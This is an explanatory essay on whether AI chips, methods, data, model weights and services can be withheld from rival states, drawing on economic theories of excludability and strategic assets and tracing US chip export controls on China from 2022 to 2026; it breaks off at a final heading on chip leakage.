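# Can AI capabilities be kept from rival states, and what follows for great-power competition?

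## What does it mean to keep an AI capability from a rival?

In economics, a good is excludable if whoever holds it can prevent others from using it. In public finance, the concept helps explain why private firms sell bread while governments pay for street lighting. It now also matters to the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2022, the US government prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. Whether such a measure can work depends a good deal on what a government wants to withhold, because an AI system combines very different things: hardware, written methods, collections of data, a very large file of numbers, and a service that people reach over the internet.

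### Excludability and rivalry

Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), a paper on economic growth, gives the definitions that most later writers use. A good is rival if one party's use of it precludes another's, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Rivalry depends only on the good itself, while excludability also depends on technology and the legal system. For example, anyone can copy a computer program's code unless encryption or a law against copying stops them. Most rival goods are also excludable, since whoever possesses one can usually keep others from using it. Romer's exception is a parking space at a shopping centre, which fits only one car but costs more to police than it is worth.

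So cost sits inside the concept from the start. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a study of whether AI can count as a public good, adopts a definition on which a good is non-excludable when keeping people from it would be prohibitively expensive. Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of good:

- Private goods are rival and excludable, like food or cars. An AI chip is one.
- Public goods are neither, like street lighting. A training method that its inventors have described in a published paper is one.
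- Club goods are excludable but non-rival, like a streaming service. A chatbot open only to subscribers comes close.
- Common-pool goods are rival but hard to fence off, like fish stocks. An AI example takes some finding. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) treats the open internet, on which companies train large models, as a commons, but copying a web page leaves the page where it was. The computers that host the page fit better: crawlers gathering training text can slow a public website for everybody, and an operator who wants the site open to all has trouble shutting them out.

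The chatbot only "comes close" to being non-rival because the chips it runs on have limited capacity. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Private or Public*, measure non-rivalry as q\*/(q\* + Q), where q\* is the point at which congestion sets in and Q is the number of users. The result is nearly 1 for a service with capacity to spare and falls to one half when Q reaches q\*. They treat excludability as a choice the company makes through its licence, prices and type of access. On their scale of non-excludability from 0 to 1, Alibaba's freely licensed Qwen scored 1.00, Meta's Llama 0.75, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 0.30 each. That ordering is plausible, but some of the non-rivalry scores are odd. Qwen scored 0.30 and Llama 1.00, yet anyone can download either one and run a private copy that other users can't slow down.

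Scores between 0 and 1 are at least suitable here, since the political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom held that excludability and rivalry both come in degrees. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020) adds that a good's classification can change when technology or institutions change. For example, a public good becomes more like a club good when a new lock lets someone control access to it, and a leak reverses that change.

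Keeping something from a rival state is harder than the case economists usually picture, in which a seller wants to shut out people who have not paid. The rival is willing to pay, can buy through somebody else, and needs only one customer in thousands to pass the thing on.

### Why knowledge is hard to hold

Romer's main concern was knowledge, which he took to be non-rival and partly excludable, and so neither a private nor a public good. His example is a design for a computer disk drive. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If it had spent 20,000 hours on the design and got a 30-megabyte drive, two factories would produce three times the original storage with twice the inputs.

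In symbols, let X stand for the rival inputs (factories, workers), A for the non-rival design, and F(A, X) for output. Multiplying the rival inputs by some number λ greater than 1 multiplies output by the same number:

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

If a better design is worth anything at all, multiplying both must do more than that:

F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X)

A firm that sells its drives for only what it costs to make one more can never earn back the cost of the engineering. Romer concluded that firms invest in technology only where they can keep at least part of the benefit for themselves. A rival that gets the engineering (A) without paying for it has to buy only the production inputs (X).

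Romer contrasts a design, which can be copied for almost nothing, with the ability to add, which belongs to a particular person and cannot be in two places at once. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. An AI researcher's skill is rival in this sense, but the researcher can resign and take it elsewhere.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why owners struggle to keep information to themselves. A buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost, so a single sale may end the seller's monopoly. Selling is also difficult because a buyer cannot judge what the information is worth before seeing it, and has no reason to pay afterwards. The owner could instead use the information privately, but any productive use reveals some of it, and staff who change employers take it with them. Arrow thought legal property rights help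 only in part, because it is so difficult to say where one item of information ends and a similar one begins. For example, if tests show that a certain metal resists high heat, another inventor who then tries chemically related metals is using that discovery. Arrow thought a patent law that could charge for such use would have to be unimaginably complex.

The metal example applies fairly well to AI. A company that sells a working product shows every competitor that it can be built and roughly where to look, even if the company has published nothing. Arrow, however, was writing about markets, and he saw leaks as an advantage for distributing existing knowledge, which a government guarding a lead would not. He also assumed a legal system that covers both parties, so that a patent holder can sue a domestic imitator, but a state often has no court where it can sue a rival for copying.

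### How an AI system comes about, and where someone could withhold it

*The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper by Ben Buchanan for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The triad is data, algorithms and computing power, or compute.

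Compute comes from specialised chips, which operators wire together by the thousand in data centres. Developers either own these chips or, more often, rent time on them from cloud companies. A government can therefore restrict a rival's access to compute by stopping the sale of chips and by stopping their rental.

Algorithms are the code and procedures that determine how a model is built and how it learns. Their inventors can publish them or keep them secret. Data is the material the model learns from, much of it text and images from the internet. Whoever assembles a dataset can decline to release it, and a website can try to block others from collecting its content.

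Training combines the three. A language model starts as a mathematical structure with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the model predicts the next word of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next guess. For GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI trained in 2020, engineers gathered almost a trillion words, filtered them to about 540 gigabytes, and ran this process for days on high-performance computers to set about 175 billion weights. Developers usually then refine a model with further rounds of training, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, which takes much less compute.

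All this produces a file, and anyone who has it and enough chips can run the model without the original data or the training code. A model is closed if its developer keeps the file on its own machines, and open-weight if the developer posts the file for download. Once the file is posted, the developer cannot take it back.

The last step is running the model for users, which engineers call inference. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimated that a single running copy might need only a few dozen chips, while training and deploying the most advanced models takes tens of thousands. But serving millions of people takes many copies, and they cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90 percent of its workload. The company that runs the service can refuse anyone an account.

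So a capability may be open at one link of this chain and closed at another. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, count seven components (compute, data, source code, weights, developers' standing instructions to the model, operational records, and people) and object to calling a whole system "open" or "closed" when each part has its own degree of openness. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about open-weight models, whose developers may still hold back the data, compute and documentation behind them. A rival that downloads such a model can use it immediately but may lack what it needs to build the next one.

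### Compute against the rest

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the one of these links that a government can best control. A chip has a finite throughput, so one user's computation displaces another's. Whoever holds the chip also controls its cables and can, at the crudest, unplug it. An intruder who breaks in over the network loses access once the owner notices. Published data and algorithms have neither property. Once someone has downloaded a paper, removing the original from its website achieves very little.

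They also rated the excludability of each input and of the trained model, grading compute high, algorithms low, and data, talent and the trained model medium. These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, so the ranking deserves more trust than the distances between grades. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Buchanan listed the centrality of computing power among the hypotheses he had brought to the Biden White House in 2021 that later came true. He is not a neutral judge of his own predictions, and an input's importance is separate from how easily someone can withhold it.

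The argument has two limits. First, it compares chips with *published* information. Sastry and colleagues accept that data and algorithms can stay private until somebody releases them, and they expected the leading companies to say less about their methods, as OpenAI had done between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. An unpublished algorithm is still non-rival, but it is excludable while it stays secret. Second, trained models are also excludable only until they leak. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), which deals with models that many parties train jointly, notes that the group can charge for access only until one participant obtains the complete model. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) calls such models partially excludable, since they can leak through theft or through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

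The other limit is that whoever possesses a chip controls who can use it. An American manufacturer can exclude a Chinese buyer up to the moment of sale, and an American cloud company can exclude a Chinese customer for as long as it rents out the machine. Once the chip is in a Chinese data centre, the Chinese owner decides who uses it, unless the manufacturer has built in some remote control. The rival can also try to make its own chips, so withholding chips keeps the capability from the rival only if it has no other way to get it.

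### Means and measures

There are four ways to withhold part of an AI system. The first is physical scarcity, which applies when one party's use of a thing prevents another's and few can make it. The second is secrecy. The third is law, including export controls, patents, contracts and criminal penalties. The fourth is refusing service, which requires that the rival depend on something the withholder continues to run. In practice these are combined. For example, a legal ban on chip exports would accomplish little if chips were not also scarce. Law alone tends to be less effective abroad, and Sastry and colleagues worry that rules on information may hamper a country's own law-abiding researchers without deterring foreign ones.

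Whether a policy succeeds also depends on the standard used to judge it. The most demanding standard is denial, which means the rival never gets the capability, or not within any period that matters. Delay means only that the rival gets it later than it otherwise would have. A third standard is that the rival needs more money, chips or engineers' time to get the same result. A rival can often shorten a delay by using more of these resources. Sastry and colleagues describe the purpose of chip export controls as *slowing* an adversary's technology. By that standard, a Chinese model that eventually matches an American one does not show that the controls failed.

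The delay that restrictions cause is hard to measure because it depends on how quickly the rival would have progressed without them. Suppose an American company reaches a certain level of capability in January, and a Chinese company reaches it eighteen months later. If the Chinese company would have needed twelve months without restrictions, the restrictions delayed it by six. Anyone can observe the eighteen-month lag, but the twelve-month figure is a guess, and most disputes over whether exclusion works are about that guess. The excluder also loses sales, and its research slows when colleagues cannot share it. A six-month lead might justify those losses, or exclusion might be more trouble than it is worth, as with Romer's parking spaces.

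With the items in the rows and the means in the columns, the questions look like this:

| | Scarcity | Secrecy | Law | Refusal of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Can the rival make its own? | Can makers hide how they produce them? | Do export rules hold once goods cross a border? | Will cloud companies refuse to rent? |
| Algorithms and know-how | How few people understand them? | How soon will others rediscover them? | Can a contract bind someone abroad? | Can a firm sell the product and hide the method? |
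| Datasets | Is there another source? | Can the holder train on them without revealing them? | Who enforces a transfer ban? | Can websites turn crawlers away? |
| Weights | Has the rival enough chips to run them? | Can the developer prevent theft? | Can any rule recall a published file? | Do a model's answers reveal enough to imitate it? |
| Services and platforms | Does the rival have a substitute? | How much can users learn from outside? | Must providers check who their customers are? | Can a blocked user return through a middleman? |

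## Why does it matter to a great power whether AI can be kept from others?

Suppose an American company invents a method that makes factories ten percent more productive, and Chinese companies copy it the same week. Both countries get richer, but the United States is no stronger relative to China than before. The invention changes the balance between them only if China gets it later, pays more for it, or gets less out of it. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) draw this kind of competition as a cause-and-effect diagram, in which each state speeds itself up by adding to its own chips, electricity and skilled workers, and tries to slow its rival down by degrading the rival's. They have not yet turned the diagram into a simulation or tested it.

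### What makes an asset strategic

Governments often call a technology "strategic" without explaining what they mean. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offered a definition in the form of a formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

*Importance* is an asset's economic or military usefulness. Freight transport, for example, contributes more to economic growth than high-end fashion does.

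An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. A company that does basic research pays the full cost but gets only some of the benefits, so it will do less research than would be best for the country. Ding and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to the armed services, since a navy has little reason to consider what its inventions would do for the air force. Without an externality, the government has nothing to correct. Infantry platoons can't do without the M240 machine gun, but Ding and Dafoe don't count it as strategic because most countries can easily make or buy it.

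*Nationalization* here means the degree to which the externality favours one nation over its rivals, not state ownership. Ding and Dafoe give a zero on this term to both basic science papers and ITER, a fusion experiment that 35 nations are building together. The papers are important and benefit many people besides their authors, but rivals can read them too. ITER would be extremely hard for anyone else to match, but whatever it achieves will spread across many countries.

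Excludability affects nationalization. Ding and Dafoe call an externality "rivalrous" when it favours one nation over another, which differs from Romer's use of the word. A training method is non-rival in Romer's sense, but while only American companies know it, its benefits go mainly to the United States, and nationalization is high. Once the method leaks, nationalization falls, even though the method is just as useful.

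A technology's benefits can stay at home even if a rival has all of it, because the rival may lack the engineers or suppliers to do much with it. A technology can therefore score high on nationalization without being very excludable.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, the product is zero if any term is zero. A very important AI method would have almost no strategic value if every rival got it immediately and used it equally well. It might still deserve government attention, since it would leave everyone better off. Ding and Dafoe treat all three terms as continuous but give no units, so the formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation.

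### Three kinds of externality

Ding and Dafoe describe a cumulative, an infrastructure and a dependency logic, each of which can give a government reason to step in.

An asset is cumulative when existing producers' experience or size makes it hard for newcomers to enter. Aircraft engines are the main example. Developing them is so expensive, and depends so much on accumulated experience, that China's defence firms still trailed the best producers despite state support. Much of the knowledge behind stealth fighters belongs to organisations, so a rival can't acquire it by stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers. Such an asset is fairly excludable without any law, but the advantage can fade, as it did in steel once production methods became standard and spread.

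The infrastructure logic applies to assets that improve many other activities, so that whoever pays for them cannot collect all the benefits. From about 1850 to 1890, railways let American workers move, factories grow and wholesalers ship perishable food across the country, which was worth far more than the railway companies could earn from it. Radar is a military example. Germany had an early lead over Britain and wasted it, though nobody had copied it, because the German navy, which had started the work, shared nothing with the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them but no fighters took off to intercept them. Britain had less advanced radar but had connected its stations to a working air defence system.

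The dependency logic concerns goods with few suppliers and few substitutes. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. The British blockade cut off these shipments, and Germany might have lost the war much earlier if its chemists had not found a way to make synthetic nitrogen. In 1941 the United States, which supplied 80 percent of Japan's oil, placed an embargo on oil exports to Japan, with devastating effects on the Japanese military. In these cases the buyer has to fear the supplier's ability to exclude it, and the damage depends on whether the buyer can find a substitute in time.

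One asset can follow several logics at once, and Ding and Dafoe think oil and computer chips follow all three. The logics can also conflict, as Winston Churchill found when he considered converting the British navy from coal to oil. Oil would make the ships faster and extend their range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import oil from distant countries.

### The lists of the 1980s

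In the 1980s and early 1990s, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake the United States in technology. Government agencies, academics and industry associations published dozens of lists of critical technologies. Ding and Dafoe later reviewed the lists to see which assets they had wrongly included or missed.

Much of the trouble came from treating everything "high-tech" as strategic. A 1986 Department of Commerce report found a $2.6 billion trade deficit in high-tech industries, which prompted a flurry of councils and commissions. But the category for office and computing machines included scales and cash registers. When analysts counted high-tech products instead of whole industries, a $17 billion deficit for 1985–88 became a $3.5 billion surplus.

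The same year, the government negotiated limits on machine tool imports from Japan and several other countries. Many of these tools were standard products that several countries made, though Japan dominated American imports of a few types, such as machines for grinding ceramics. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, who would have made the United States less dependent on Japan.

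Meanwhile, defence planners overlooked rayon. In November 1988 the clothing company Avtex announced that it was closing, and the military learned that Avtex was the only producer of a rayon fibre it needed for missiles and rockets. Approving a replacement would have taken longer than the supply would last, so officials negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open. Planners knew that software was important but did too little to coordinate it. The Pentagon's weapons systems used 400 programming languages and variants, and the armed services fiercely resisted a common standard.

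American officials got some things right. They protected supercomputers more actively than steel, for example, which made sense because experience with one generation of supercomputers helped in building the next. Ding and Dafoe don't claim that better lists would have decided the contest. Japan's economic troubles weakened its machine tool industry anyway, so the dependence that Washington feared never became a lasting problem. Because Ding and Dafoe judged the lists with decades of hindsight, the case illustrates their theory but doesn't really test it.

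Applying the theory to AI, Ding and Dafoe concluded that all three logics are present but that infrastructure matters most, because AI could improve so many sectors. They thought policymakers paid disproportionate attention to dependency, and to chips in particular. This focus could hurt the United States in the market for chipmaking machines, about half of which American firms held. Refusing to sell the machines to China would exploit China's dependence, but European and Japanese competitors could pick up the lost sales. Because the industry is also cumulative, its firms need as much revenue as they can get. A government that excludes a rival this way may therefore give up some of its own lead.

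### Adoption and first movers

All of this assumes that having a technology first gives a state a large advantage, but the political scientist Michael Horowitz has argued that it often doesn't. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that a state adopting a military innovation needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Together, Horowitz calls these adoption capacity.

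Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives several examples of countries gaining a military advantage by making better use of technology their rivals also had. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but valued it mainly for planes that could spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it as a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare. In the mid-19th century every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move armies quickly. In 1940 Britain and France had tanks, radios and aircraft, as Germany did, but they lacked Germany's way of fighting with them. The losing side in each case had access to the equipment, so the other side's advantage did not depend on an export ban.

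Organisational capacity is hard to measure in advance, which is a weakness of the theory. According to YRIS's *Book Review* of the 2010 book, Horowitz judged how rigid a military was partly by how long ago its country had last changed regime or lost a major war. When he applied the theory to terrorist groups, critics in H-Diplo/ISSF objected that a group's size was a better guide than its age. Horowitz warns that explanations based on a military's culture can become circular, because it is hard to know whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried.

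Horowitz argues that if militaries mostly adapt commercial AI, such as image recognition, companies will spread it around the world and rivals will quickly catch up. Railways spread this way in the 19th century because shipping goods was profitable everywhere. But the most valuable military uses of AI may have no civilian equivalent. For example, a system that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed might depend on classified research and be difficult to copy. Horowitz calls this kind of AI "excludable" and expects it to give early adopters a larger and longer advantage. In both cases, the cost of computing keeps most countries from training their own systems, but a finished algorithm is software and spreads more easily.

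Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. He mostly set more general AI aside, though he doubted that any country would get far enough ahead to lock in its lead before others caught up. Today's language models do many tasks, and a bank and an army can use the same model. That makes his commercial scenario look more relevant than it did in 2018, although connecting a model to weapons and command systems could still be slow, secret work.

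### General-purpose technologies

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies, focusing on general-purpose technologies. These keep improving, come to be used in most sectors and need many complementary inventions before their benefits appear. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he summarizes the argument by saying that a technology has an impact only when it reaches the people who could use it, which for something like electricity means people in nearly every sector.

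Leading-sector theory, which Ding opposes, holds that a country rises by dominating new, fast-growing industries and so should guard its inventions closely. But in the late 19th century Germany had the most celebrated chemical industry, and yet the United States pulled ahead, which Ding attributes to machine tools spreading through American manufacturing. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics, but computers spread more widely through the American economy and helped produce the productivity boom of the 1990s. Ding argues that training large numbers of ordinary engineers made the difference. Mechanics' institutes did this through evening lectures during Britain's industrial revolution, and computer science degrees did it for computing.

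Ding adds in *Research*, a page summarising his own work, that judging China by its inventions overstates its strength, because China is much weaker at spreading them. He and Dafoe extend the argument to armed forces, using electricity as their case. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes warfare broadly but after a long delay, and favours militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

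In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debated Ding's book with him. Daniel Drezner objected that nobody can reliably predict which technologies will prove general-purpose, and that few politicians plan for benefits decades away. Ding replied that patent data offers some early signs, and that leaders can at least use the theory to see what not to do. His example was shutting out Chinese students, who add to the supply of AI engineers in the United States. In his view, American policymakers are so fixated on stopping leaks to China that they neglect competing on adoption, where the United States is well placed to win.

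David Kang offered a simpler explanation, that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States. Ding answered that Japan was a serious challenger, because its economy had reached 71 percent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65 percent for China's today. That is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't show that slow adoption held Japan back. Causes are hard to separate with only a few industrial revolutions to study.

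Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI might be a special case, since it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread. I think this is the more important doubt for AI.

If AI systems can do much of the engineering that adoption requires, adoption may take years rather than decades, and having the best system first would matter more.

### If AI proves hard to exclude

Under Ding and Dafoe's formula, even important AI is less strategic if rivals can easily obtain and use it. The parts that remain scarce, such as advanced chips, would keep their strategic value.

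If AI can't be kept from others, Horowitz expects leads to be short and many countries to compete. He compares this to the late 19th century, when Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States all competed in steel, chemicals and electricity. Militaries with systems of similar quality might then compete on how many they have or how well they use them. If AI can be kept from others, he expects the advantages to go to powers such as the United States, China and Russia, with severe consequences for any of them that fails to adapt. He thinks the leading military is most at risk of failing to adapt, because it has the least reason to doubt its methods.

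Ding's prediction changes least if every major power can get AI. He expects the one with the broadest base of engineers to gain the most from it, and he thinks this would be largely true even if some powers couldn't get it. But a country that can't get enough chips to run AI systems may also adopt AI more slowly, which complicates his argument.

*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, points out that a state can keep an AI system to itself and still benefit from it if the system's value is mainly military. If the value is mainly economic, the state has to let companies and probably allies use the system, and each additional user makes a leak more likely. Restricting access also achieves little if rivals can soon build an equivalent system.

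### What a delay is worth

Suppose exclusive use of an AI capability is worth 10 units a month to the country that has it, and keeping it from a rival costs 60 units in enforcement, lost sales and slower research. If the country does nothing, the rival catches up after 4 months.

If exclusion stretches the lag to 12 months, the country gets 8 extra months, worth 80 units, and comes out 20 ahead. If exclusion stretches the lag only to 9 months, the 5 extra months are worth 50 units, and the country loses 10. In symbols:

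net value = v × (L₁ − L₀) − C

Here v is the value of a month's exclusive use, L₁ the lag with exclusion, L₀ the lag without it, and C the cost. The policy breaks even at a lag of 10 months.

A government that credited its policy with all 9 months of the lag, including the 4 it would have had anyway, would report a gain of 30 units instead of a loss of 10. The result also depends on the guess about L₀. If the rival would have lagged by 7 months without the policy, the policy would lose 10 units even with a 12-month lag.

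The leader's advantage also depends on how quickly each country adopts the capability. Suppose the leader needs 10 months to put it to use after inventing it, while the rival needs only 4 months after obtaining it. Without exclusion, the rival obtains it in month 4 and is using it by month 8, two months before the leader. If exclusion extends the lag to 12 months, the rival starts using it in month 16, and the leader has 6 months of exclusive use. The leader could get the same 6 months without exclusion by cutting its own adoption time from 10 months to 2, which is the better policy if it costs less than 60 units.

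How much capability a month's lead represents may also change as technology improves. Suppose both sides' AI systems gain 2 points a month on some test and the rival is 6 months behind, a gap of 12 points. If both sides speed up to 4 points a month and the lag stays at 6 months, the gap grows to 24 points. Even if the rival cut its lag to 4 months, it would be 16 points behind, 4 more than at the start.

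A 6-month lead gives a state a larger advantage when AI capability doubles more quickly. If capability doubles every 6 months, the leader's systems are twice as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every 3 months, they are four times as capable.

Delaying a rival may be worthwhile when progress is fast, even if it isn't when progress is slow. If the value of a month's exclusive use rose from 10 units to 20, stretching the lag to 9 months would produce a net gain of 40 units instead of a net loss of 10. But a month's lead doesn't necessarily become more valuable as the gap in test scores grows. An army that is still learning to use last year's systems gets little from being 24 points ahead instead of 12, and faster progress may widen the gap between two countries' laboratories much more than the gap between their armies or economies.

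## Can the United States keep advanced chips from China?

By the arithmetic above, excluding a rival is worthwhile only if it causes enough delay to outweigh the drawbacks. Governments have the best chance of achieving this with chips, because officials can count them and only a handful of firms can make the best ones. The United States has been trying to keep advanced chips from China since October 2022. It has changed which chips it withholds several times, and Chinese companies have meanwhile used weaker chips designed to comply with the rules, smuggled chips, and chips rented in other countries.

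### A supply chain with very few firms

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but don't make them. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, uses lithography machines to print the circuits onto silicon. Another plant then packages the chip with stacks of fast memory.

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank IAPS, gives figures for how concentrated this supply chain is. Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, including the ones Google designs for itself. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The fast memory comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

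Most of these firms aren't American. To reach them, Washington can persuade their governments to pass matching rules, or it can use the foreign direct product rule. This rule extends American export law to a foreign-made item if its maker relied on certain American technology, software or equipment, as practically every advanced foundry does. The version for AI chips applies worldwide, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

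IAPS compares compute to oil in the Second World War and argues that chip production is even more concentrated than oil production was. It estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15 percent. It attributes the gap partly to the cost of building data centres and partly to export controls, so the gap alone doesn't show how much the controls achieved.

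The comparison with oil is also imperfect, because a navy burns its oil and needs more, whereas a chip keeps working for years. Chips that Chinese companies bought before the controls still run, as do those that have got around the controls since. Chips are also much easier to smuggle than oil, since a top AI chip worth tens of thousands of dollars fits in hand luggage.

### What a rule has to specify

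An export control has to specify which chips it covers, because a ban on all chips would include those in phones and washing machines. It also has to specify which countries and companies can't have them. The Entity List, for example, names companies that American firms can't supply without a licence, which the government will probably refuse. A control can also cover chipmaking tools, since otherwise the buyer could make its own chips.

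The main measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16).

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 on processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Link speed matters because training a large model means splitting the work among thousands of chips. Nvidia could avoid the restriction by slowing the links without slowing the processor. It did this with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market.

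A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed condition and added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. The new limit was meant to keep people from getting around the rule by combining many small chips. Sellers of somewhat weaker chips had to notify the government first, and one threshold for that group was a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored just below that threshold, at 2,368.

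| Nvidia chip | TPP (approx.) | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

Any threshold of this kind gives manufacturers a reason to sell a chip just below it. Customers want the best chip they can legally buy, and a manufacturer that doesn't offer one loses the sale to a competitor that does. Selling such a chip isn't necessarily evasion. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China as long as they withheld the top products.

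A rule based on one kind of performance can miss another. The H20 does about 15 percent as much arithmetic per second as the H100 but moves data to and from its memory slightly faster. Memory speed often limits how fast a model can answer users, so the H20 is much better for that job than its score suggests.

### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

The October 2022 controls covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The 2023 revision changed the thresholds. It also extended licensing to more countries and more chipmaking equipment (see the trade law firm ST&R's summary, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, 2023). The extra countries mattered because a chip sold to a third country can end up in China.

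Two further rules covered the supply chain behind the chips. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory. A Chinese designer would struggle to build a competitive AI chip without that memory. The following month, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) placed new requirements on foundries. Investigators had found TSMC-made silicon in an AI chip from Huawei, a Chinese company already blacklisted by the United States. Under the new rule, a foundry has to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer has approved status or the foundry can show otherwise.

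The most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, days before it left office. Earlier controls had mostly covered China and countries that might pass chips to it. The new rule would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could have bought almost none, and most other countries would each have been limited to very roughly 50,000 H100s over three years.

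The rule also contained the first American export control on model weights. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but exempted published weights. The weight control followed from the chip controls, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

Industry and allied governments objected strongly, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that the rule would have stymied the global AI ecosystem and wasn't worth replacing, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November 2026 the administration formally rescinded most of the rule. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, says the rescinded parts included the control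 on weights. That month Kessler's bureau also imposed new licence requirements on Singapore, Malaysia and several other countries.

### Selling the chips after all

Meanwhile, the administration wavered over what China could buy. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, the chip Nvidia had built to comply with export rules. In July it let them resume, after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In August, Becher writes, the government announced it would take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

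In December 2025 the government went much further and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. Its share would be 25 percent, according to *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same processor, so its score is nearly seven times the H20's. In eight months the government had gone from blocking a deliberately weakened chip to licensing one that its rules had restricted since 2022. It did not extend the approval to the newer Blackwell generation.

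A share of the revenue also gives the government a reason to want the sales. That doesn't prove money drove the decision, since Nvidia and its supporters made a separate argument that refusing to sell would give Huawei a protected home market. But if selling the H200 to China was a security risk, the 25 percent payment did not reduce it.

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that a House committee released (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None of those chips had shipped by then, and Kessler said in July that "very few" H200s had gone to China since. By late November Nvidia had stopped selling H200s there and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had just made $2.4 billion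 in a quarter from less advanced chips.

Part of the explanation is probably that China's government didn't want the chips. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials have since warned companies against buying American chips. The large technology companies that applied to buy H200s evidently did want them.

Beijing has understandable reasons for refusing. Every American chip a Chinese company buys is a sale that a Chinese manufacturer loses, and the H20 affair had just shown that Washington could cut off supplies suddenly. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, China was limiting its dependency while accepting less computing power in the meantime. This makes American policy harder to judge, because the Chinese government, rather than American controls, kept some of the missing chips out of Chinese data centres.

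### How many chips leak

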